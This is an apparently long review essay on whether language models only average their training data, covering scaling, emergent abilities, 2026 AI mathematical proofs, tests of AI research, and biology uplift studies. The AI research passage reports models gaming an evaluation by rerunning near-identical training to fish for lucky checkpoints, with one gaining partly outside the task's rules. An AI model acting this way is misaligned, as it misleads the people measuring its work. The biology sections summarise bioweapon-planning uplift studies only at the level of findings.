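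Li gives the example of Hackergame, a yearly computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year. An average of the web would contain almost nothing about the contest. But the largest open models still could not reliably identify the field and work of a researcher with only 10 to 50 citations, so they lack much of the obscure knowledge that exists.

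### Specialist text and hazardous knowledge

Dangerous specialist knowledge usually makes up a small part of a model's training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues studied this situation with harmless material in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They mixed 320,000 short, invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The smaller models learned almost none of the biographies. Above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%, and that size was larger when the biographies made up a smaller share of the text.

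Extra training barely helped models below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 20% of its training text, even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

The researchers explain this as a packing problem. Training uses each unit of a model's limited capacity for whatever lowers the total error most. In smaller models that is web text, so the biographies get almost no capacity. As models grow, each unit added for web text lowers the error less, and at some point using the next unit for the biographies lowers it more. Models then learn most of the biographies within a narrow range of sizes.

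If the same pattern holds for hazardous specialist text, a small model may learn almost nothing about a dangerous subject while a larger one trained on the same data learns it well. This is an inference, because these studies used trivia, invented biographies and other ordinary text. Real specialist subjects make up a far smaller share of training data than the 10% to 40% that Gu and colleagues used, so their results don't give the threshold for a real subject. Recalling a fact is also easier than carrying out a procedure that depends on it.

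The inference has other limits. A model cannot memorise what nobody has written down, and developers can remove hazardous text before training. Search tools also make size less important. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the models no longer did poorly on rare questions. A simple keyword search also helped, most of all with the rarest facts. A small model with a good search tool may therefore match a larger model without one. The search tool makes the small model more hazardous and leaves the large one as hazardous as before.

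### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Storing more facts cannot explain everything that larger models do better, because many tasks also require skill. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of emergent abilities, which larger models have but which were not predictable from smaller models' results. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it.

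Arithmetic is the standard example. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects from law to mathematics. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 billion to 280 billion did substantially better.

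One instructive case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google later passed the test with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with no major change in design, which showed that the earlier failure was due to model size.

*Predictability and Surprise* compares jumps in ability as models grow to daily weather, which is harder to forecast than a season's average. It warns that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

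### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If an answer counts only when every part is right, a model that steadily gets better at the parts can appear to improve suddenly.

Suppose a task has 30 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*³⁰.

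| Reliability of each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

The number of correct steps rises only slightly, from 27 to 29.7, but the ability to complete whole tasks goes from almost absent to dependable.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement with size became gradual. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced artificial emergent abilities in image models by choosing a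 harsh enough scoring rule.

The formula simplifies real tasks by treating steps as independent, as the paper notes in a footnote. A model that misunderstands an assignment may get many steps wrong at once, and a user who notices a mistake can try again. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the user can detect a failure and retry once, the chance that a step fails twice is 1%. The chance of completing the task then rises from 4% to 74%, as it would with a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

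### Whether the objection removes the worry

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that his findings might put to rest the concern about unpredictable abilities. He has a good case. If a model's reliability on each step improves smoothly, developers can measure the steps and anticipate the danger. On this view, the surprise comes from using a poor test.

But much real harm is all-or-nothing too. A thief who opens four of a vault's five locks steals nothing. If an attack needs 30 correct steps, the public cares about completed attacks, and those follow the last column of the table. Changing the score makes the trend easier to see but does not make the harm arrive more gradually.

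But some attempts do harm without fully succeeding. A partly successful fraud still costs its victims money, and a failed attack can injure people. Partial credit is the more realistic score for harms like these, and hazard should increase more gradually.

The objection therefore implies that advance warning is possible, but only if evaluators know which steps matter and measure them accurately. In the 30-step example, an evaluator who estimated per-step reliability at 0.95 when it was actually 0.97 would predict a success rate of 21% instead of 40%. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers well before their scores improved, but they still could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise.

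### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Later research suggests that scoring explains many jumps but not all. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that partial credit can also be misleading. If the correct sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object to the strict threshold Schaeffer and his co-authors used for what counted as a jump. The jump in a series of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have fallen far short of it.

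Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. Berti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Du and colleagues, who trained models of three sizes. They found that performance on several tests stayed near chance until general prediction error fell below a certain level, then improved abruptly, even under scores that gave partial credit. The sudden learning of biographies that Gu and colleagues observed also appeared in the models' prediction error, which is measured on a continuous scale.

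*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that combines parts of both views. Researchers normally train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. They then tested whether the models could add longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the general method and those that had not. The chance that a model learned the method rose gradually with size.

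Each model's success or failure was therefore real, and it still showed up under a partial-credit score. But whether a series of models showed a jump or a steady rise depended partly on luck. Some models had the ability at a size well below the one where most did, so a safety test on one small model could miss an ability that another training run of the same size would have produced.

According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) examined thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests. This seems to contradict the idea that abilities appear in jumps, but averaging may explain it. If models acquire an ability at different sizes, an average over thousands of them will look smooth even if every one of them jumps.

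Mixed tests can mislead in the other direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how combining easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold when progress on each group is smoother. It recommends taking claims of emergence more seriously if the jump persists across different scoring methods, groups of questions and prompts, and if researchers can find a change inside the model that explains it. Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues listed have not yet had that last check.

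### Why specific abilities are hard to forecast

A smooth trend can still be hard to predict. A year after the "mirage" paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined why forecasts of test scores remain poor when forecasts of general prediction error are good. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) covers five families of models and 12 multiple-choice tests.

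"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast largely because of the wrong answers. Suppose more training raises the probability a model gives the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises the probability of the most likely wrong answer from 15% to 35%. The model switches from right to wrong, even though it now gives the right answer a higher probability. To forecast its score, a researcher also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change.

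On a test of school science questions, the probability that models assigned to the right answer closely followed training compute for about 90% of questions. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the result closely followed compute for only about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and partial credit did little to restore it. This makes the 2023 paper less reassuring, because performance may still be hard to predict even with a score that removes sudden jumps.

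Research since then has made some jumps more predictable. Gu and colleagues showed that the share of specialist text a model needs before it starts learning the material varies with the model's size in a regular, mathematical way, and they confirmed this with real facts from Wikipedia. Du and colleagues found that a model's general prediction error was often a better guide to its abilities than its size was. But Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which two models with the same prediction error had very different abilities.

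Any forecast tied to model size also goes out of date as training improves. Wei and colleagues noted that better data could produce the same ability in a smaller model, and the Densing Law suggests that this now happens quickly for reasoning, though not for obscure facts. Hooker concludes that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and therefore argues against legal thresholds based on training compute.

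AI developers often test ideas on small models first because it is cheaper. But Gu and colleagues found that a small model's results on a narrow subject may be little or no help in predicting how a larger one will do. If a small model fails a test of specialist hazardous knowledge, that is weak evidence that a larger model trained on the same text would fail it too.

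## Whether a model can produce knowledge that its sources lacked

The third premise of the averaging argument is that an average contains only know-how that at least one source already had. Language models do not simply average their sources, but the premise could still be true of them if training on existing text left them unable to go beyond it. In mathematics, AI systems have gone beyond it, solving several famous open problems in 2026. The evidence is weaker in fields where people have to test ideas by experiment.

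### The novelty horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a formal case for a limit. They begin with three things that training fixes: the date of the latest document, the range of the examples, and the probabilities the model learned from them. A task lies beyond the model's "novelty horizon" if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training examples.
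- It requires causal reasoning that the learned probabilities do not contain.
- It concerns events, theories or data that became available only after the latest document.

If each training example were a pin on a board, the convex hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the pins. Every point in that area is a weighted average of the pins, so the first condition is premise 3 in geometric form. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that a language model can only recombine or interpolate what it has seen. They argue that larger models, more data and better prompts would not help, because the limit comes from how these models work.

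The researchers tested the idea on an electrical short circuit containing diodes, which limit the voltage. Such a circuit departs from Ohm's law, the textbook rule that voltage equals current times resistance. They asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program that would generate realistic measurements. They gave the model only the basic voltages and currents in one version and the full experimental procedure in another. They then compared both sets of data with readings from a real circuit.

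The real readings deviated from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, because the voltage and current measurements have separate errors. The data the model produced with little guidance deviated by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is only rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity from the others. With the full procedure, the model's data stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' distinctive effect does not appear, and a few extreme values dominated the distribution. Asking the model for numbers directly, without a program, worked no better.

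This is a good reason not to use a chatbot in place of an experiment, but it is weak evidence for a limit on discovery. Human experts could not deduce a particular sensor's readings without taking them either. A good engineer would have given the two measurements separate errors, but this is a standard idea that takes only a line or two of code, so the model's mistake was about existing knowledge. Results from one circuit and one class of model also cannot show what language models of every size are unable to do.

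### What a boundary around the data rules out

A deeper problem with the definition is that the convex hull depends on how one turns text into numbers, and Kimuya and colleagues ask only for "an appropriate vector space". Suppose one records, for each position in a sentence, a 1 for the word that appears there and a 0 for every other word. Averaging different sentences always produces fractions, so no sentence is an average of other sentences. Every sentence missing from the training text would then lie outside the hull, yet models write new sentences all the time. If one instead records only a text's length and its number of equations, almost any new text would fall inside the hull, including a correct proof of an open problem. The condition can't be used to predict anything until someone chooses a way to turn text into numbers and shows that models fail on the tasks it places outside the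 hull.

The condition about causal reasoning depends on what a model has learned, which researchers can find out only by testing it. A model may learn a rule from thousands of examples and apply it to a case that none of them covered. If researchers decide that a task lies beyond the horizon because the model failed at it, they cannot then use the horizon to explain the failure.

The condition about dates holds for events, because a model with no search tool cannot know who won last week's match. But the condition also covers theories that first appear after training, and some of those follow from what people already knew, just as the repair can be worked out from one page in each of two manuals.

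Theoretical computer scientists have studied a simplified version of the question. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) describes a game in which an opponent chooses a "language" (a set of valid strings) from a list and reveals its members one at a time. The learner usually cannot work out which language it is, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that the learner can always reach a point after which everything it produces is valid and previously unseen. For example, a learner that has seen 4, 10, 16 and 28 may not know whether the rule is "even numbers" or "one more than a multiple of three", but it can still produce 22, which fits both.

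A learner that must eventually stop making mistakes may produce only a small part of what is valid. Strauss and colleagues show that a learner can cover more if it may keep making mistakes at a rate that falls towards zero. The difference is greatest when the examples reveal almost nothing of the language. A learner that may keep making occasional mistakes can then cover nearly all of the language, while the share that a learner is guaranteed to cover if it must eventually stop making them falls to almost nothing.

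These theorems show that a learner can produce valid new output even if it learns only from examples. They do not show that real models make discoveries, because they concern idealised learners with unlimited time, and a valid new string can be trivial. They also suggest that a learner exploring beyond its examples will make more errors, so it is valuable to have a way of catching them.

### Majority votes and stronger chess

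Averaging can itself produce something better than any source. Suppose five judges each decide a case correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 25 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The gain disappears if the judges all learned from the same faulty textbook and so make the same mistakes. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

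Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in chess. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict moves in games from Lichess, a website that gives stronger players higher ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at a level of about 1500.

The models outplayed their teachers only when sampling at a very low temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher. It plays as though it picked a teacher at random for each move, so its expected score is the average of theirs. Premise 3 is correct in that case. At a temperature close to 0, the model always plays the move with the most support among its teachers, as if they had taken a majority vote. Weak players tend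 to make different blunders, so their votes for bad moves are split among many options, while a good move gets many votes. Much of the improvement came from a few positions where a blunder would have badly hurt the model's chances of winning.

The effect also requires varied mistakes. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The moves in its training games varied less, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players' mistakes were too similar to cancel out. They describe a 1000-rated player as resembling a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but say that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors.

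Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that models can devise solutions that human experts could not. The models probably chose moves that many of the people they learned from would have found when playing well. But a model of this kind is more reliable than anyone it learned from. This reliability affects how dangerous the model is because a person attempting a long task with its help may benefit more from making fewer mistakes than from a new idea.

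### Joining what different people know

A majority vote would normally discard an answer that only one expert gives. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined when a model can still give that answer. They invented a world of people and places, created imaginary experts who each knew part of it, and trained models on what the experts wrote.

In one experiment, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest. A model trained on their answers got more than 80% of questions right, because the wrong answers varied and the right one was usually the most common. In another experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. A model can therefore learn a specialist's answer even if most people would get the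 question wrong, as long as those people rarely write about the subject.

In the hardest experiment, the model had to answer questions whose answers no expert knew. A question might ask for the language of a person's birthplace, when one expert knew where the person was born and another knew the language of that place. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that used only simple associations between words. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact (in this example, the birthplace) before answering, its accuracy rose to more than 60%.

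This contradicts a strict reading of premise 3, since the model gave correct answers that none of its sources could have given. It also gives some support to people who doubt that size solves everything, because preliminary tests suggested that larger models would do little better at joining two facts without writing out the steps. Abreu and colleagues cite earlier research by Press and colleagues, who found that larger models were no better than smaller ones at combining facts they knew separately. A larger model has more facts to combine, but it may still have to write out the steps to combine them.

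Joining two facts is a modest form of novelty. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources had.

### Search with a checker

One way for a model to produce knowledge that its sources lacked is to propose many answers and have a checker reject the wrong ones. If each proposal has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, three million independent proposals have a 95% chance of including a correct one. Someone who asked the model once would almost certainly get a wrong answer, and so would someone who took the most common of its three million answers.

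Checking each step helps much more than checking only the finished solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each one. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 10²⁰ tries. If the checker can confirm each step before the model moves on, each step takes about 100 tries and the whole solution takes about 1,000. Real problems are rarely this simple. A program can check whether a step in a proof is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof, so the model also needs some way to judge which steps are promising.

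*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an example from January 2026, in which a system called TTT-Discover optimised a piece of graphics-chip code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its version was more than 15% better than the best human ones. The engineers who had set the task judged its strategy to be "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The code was new even though the strategy was familiar, and someone who wanted to use the code would have no reason to care whether the strategy was new too.

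### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Unlike a search, reinforcement learning changes the model, by raising the probability of whatever led to a success. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 1% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of success. After ten rounds, it succeeds about 91% of the time. The model generates the successful solutions itself, so they need not appear in any document.

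D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strategies that human players had not discovered in centuries of play. AlphaGo Zero was not a language model, and Go has exact rules and a clear winner. But the program never saw a human game, so its skill must have come from practice rather than from averaging human play.

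Reinforcement learning needs some success to start from, because a model that always fails gives it nothing to reinforce. It may therefore only make existing abilities more reliable. For example, on the school mathematics problems that Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used, the original model could find nearly as many correct answers as the later versions if it had 16 attempts.

Greater reliability can let a model produce new results on long problems, because a small gain on each step greatly raises the chance of completing them all. A more reliable model might complete an argument that nobody has completed before, even if it uses only familiar steps.

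### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against premise 3, because nobody can solve an open problem by repeating or blending existing answers to it. Three results from the autumn of 2026 illustrate this.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, within a finite time. The company published the proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

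OpenAI attributes the proof to an internal AI system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find it, at considerable cost. People chose the problem and built the system, and coverage differs on who gets the credit. Quanta Magazine credits AI in the headline of *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but credits "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the article's summary.

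People may have contributed more than that. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the case is weaker evidence that the system had an original idea, although it would still show that AI can turn an unpublished idea into a finished proof. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to produce and release their own proof that flows can break down even without an outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discusses their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

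In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* in its bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each formula written out in full has more than two quintillion terms. There is a well-known shortcut for calculating the determinant, but the new proofs show that there is none for the permanent, in the sense that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Trying methods one by one could never establish this, because there are infinitely many.

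**Matrix multiplication.** Also in November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the number of operations needed to multiply two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ operations, and decades of research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper added the proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

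The exponent is especially hard to reconcile with the averaging argument. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong number.

A defender of premise 3 could reply that these proofs are only recombinations, because every theorem follows from axioms and techniques that people already knew. In a sense this is true. But if "blending" includes working out whatever follows from existing knowledge, the premise no longer sets a useful limit, because it would allow a model to design any machine, medicine or weapon that someone could design from published science.

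Kimuya and colleagues could reply differently. They accept that a model could cross the novelty horizon with additions such as a simulator or a system for causal reasoning, but they would then call it a hybrid. One could argue that thousands of agents working together are also more than a language model. The claim would then hold for a bare model answering on its own, but it would have little bearing on hazard, since people can use hybrids too.

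### A test of research invention

AI systems have done much worse at inventing new ways to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

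Neither model came close to matching the human method's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and part of the gain came from outside the rules of the task. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and they thought even this gain probably came from methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5 made no real progress, and Epoch AI put its score at 2%.

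Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from random variation, which Claude Fable 5 described as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Repeated attempts are harmless when a proof checker tests the result, because a correct proof is valid no matter how many failures came before it. But when measurements are noisy, the best of many attempts can be luck. A worthless method with a 5% chance of passing a test has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries.

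Two newer models did not match the human method, even though their training data probably described it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye infer that models are limited in carrying out ideas as well as in coming up with them. They also note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. This was a single task, so it does not show how well models would do on others.

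*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. According to the article, most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified answers, which show little about whether an agent can choose a good question or recognise a convincing answer.

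### When knowing less helps

Some evidence suggests that broad knowledge makes a model's ideas more conventional. D'Ambrosio and colleagues made small models ignorant of one subject, then asked them to solve problems in it. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on text with the subject removed. They continued training models with 7 billion parameters without the subject until the models had forgotten much of it. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then developed each idea into a practical proposal.

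Another AI model scored the ideas for novelty, usefulness and feasibility. The ignorant 1-billion-parameter model's inventions for dental hygiene were more novel but less feasible than those of a normal model of the same size. One was a "tongue stone" that a person would push around the mouth with the tongue to clean the teeth. After Gemini developed the ideas, the ignorant model's were as feasible as the normal model's and remained more novel. The ignorant 7-billion-parameter models' ideas about dental hygiene, vaccination and neuroevolution (designing neural networks by imitating evolution) were also more novel. Telling a normal model to pretend it knew nothing about the subject did not work as well.

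This partly supports premise 2, since models with more knowledge of a subject tended to give more conventional answers, but it does not show that larger models are less inventive. Lacking knowledge of neuroevolution helped the 7-billion-parameter model but not the small one. Lacking knowledge of backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, did not help the larger model. D'Ambrosio and colleagues think the harder subjects were beyond the models' general ability. In this experiment, producing novel ideas required a capable model without fixed habits, and making those ideas workable required an even more capable one.

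The scores also measure how new an idea seemed to an AI judge. Nobody built the tongue stone or tested whether it cleans teeth.

### From computer checks to laboratory tests

Success in mathematics carries over to other fields only in part, because fields differ in how quickly and reliably people can check an idea.

| Field | How people check an idea | What limits the number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
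| Mathematics | A program checks every step of the proof | Computing time |
| Making software faster | They run the program and time it | Computing time |
| Methods of training AI | They train a model and test it | Cost and random variation |
| Laboratory science | They carry out an experiment | Time, materials, skill and random variation |

If one in every 1,000 of a model's ideas works, a computer that checks 1,000 an hour will find a good one in about an hour, while a laboratory that tests ten a week will need about two years. Most laboratories therefore cannot run the huge searches that suit mathematics. Reinforcement learning is slower too, because each reward requires an experiment.

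How long the laboratory needs, however, depends heavily on the quality of the ideas. If a better model raises the share of ideas that work from one in 1,000 to one in 20, the same laboratory needs about two weeks. Some of the abilities behind the 2026 proofs, such as following a long argument without mistakes and noticing that two known results conflict, could help with this, though nobody has shown how much. A proof also follows entirely from its assumptions, while an experiment may fail because of a fact about the material that nobody has measured and that reasoning alone cannot supply.

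A simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. When scientists understand the physics well, a computer can reject most bad designs before any laboratory work. But a model searching for a high score may find designs that score well because of the simulation's errors if the physics is not well understood, much as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 benefited from random variation.

Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim, but how far it fails depends on the field. Computer security is more like mathematics, since a computer can often check immediately whether an attempt worked, and models have already done original security research. Biology is less like mathematics, because even a promising new sequence remains a guess until someone tests it in a laboratory.

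## Whether known information can add to the danger: studies in biology

The fourth premise of the averaging argument is that only new know-how adds hazard, which would mean that a model passing on what specialists already know could not make anyone more dangerous. Biology is the best place to test this premise because researchers have repeatedly compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Models released since 2025 have helped beginners a great deal on written and computer tasks, but they made little measurable difference in the one large laboratory trial.

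### The sceptical case

In their 2025 review, Peppin and colleagues doubt that language models add much to the danger from biology, partly because they accept the US biotechnology commission's January 2024 finding that models gave no information beyond what was on the internet. They also cite the controlled studies of the time, in which people with a model did not do significantly better than people without one.

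Peppin and colleagues add that besides information, an attacker needs to get materials and equipment, acquire practical skills and complete a series of later stages, any of which can fail. They cite one estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no experiment on how better information affects the later stages, so they urged researchers to study the whole chain from intention to harm.

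Only the commission's finding relies on premise 4. The point about later stages would also apply to a model that produced completely new information, because people would still need a laboratory to use it. The controlled studies do not rely on the premise either, since they measured how well people did regardless of where their information came from.

### Public knowledge that the user lacks

The usual reply is that know-how can matter because it is new to the user, even if specialists already know it. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting a complete answer to a typed question and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website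 cannot help when something goes wrong halfway through. Similarly, a car owner whose brakes still squeal after a repair can't learn from the public manual which step he got wrong.

This reply shows only that public knowledge could add to the danger. If public information is easy to find and use, people with only the internet should do about as well as people who also have a model.

### The first controlled studies

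In a 2023 exercise, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that models would make dangerous biology widely accessible. But as Peppin and colleagues point out, the exercise had no internet-only group for comparison, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had contributed.

In a study published in 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. It recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and of language models, and randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model. The teams with a model did not produce significantly better attack plans.

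OpenAI ran a larger study the same year, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Some participants could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, access to GPT-4 improved the accuracy of participants' answers at most mildly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

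A nonsignificant result may mean that a model made no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one. RAND's 45 participants worked in teams of three, so the comparison rested on only 15 teams. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to better research. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in both studies, so they are less independent than they appear.

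### Later results on written and computer tasks

Anthropic later ran several trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence specialists graded the plans. People who used the Claude 4 models, released in 2025, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic contrasts this with RAND's result and attributes the difference to better models. That is plausible, although the two studies also had different participants and graders.

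Models had meanwhile overtaken most specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. The two organizations developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists. The questions cover practical laboratory problems, many of which the experts had met in their own experiments, and the answers are deliberately hard to find with a search engine. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that experts with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialty.

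AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that GPT-4o outscored 53% of virology experts on a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored 75%, and OpenAI's o3, the newest model tested, outscored 95%. These results suggest that a model does more than save people a search, because the experts could search and most still did worse. But the test measures a model's knowledge, and a beginner might not know what to ask or what to do with the answer.

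The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether beginners can get that knowledge out of a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology laboratory procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9).

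Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 does not multiply the chance by 4.7. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 1.18, which is a 54% chance of success, or 2.7 times the original 20%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success almost five times more likely. That would be roughly right only if success were rare.

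### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The most detailed study of written and computer tasks came from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using several models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long task, either with or without models.

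Across eight sets of tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, making a correct answer about three and a half times as likely. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time, so the comparison with experts is only approximate. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two groups of beginners.

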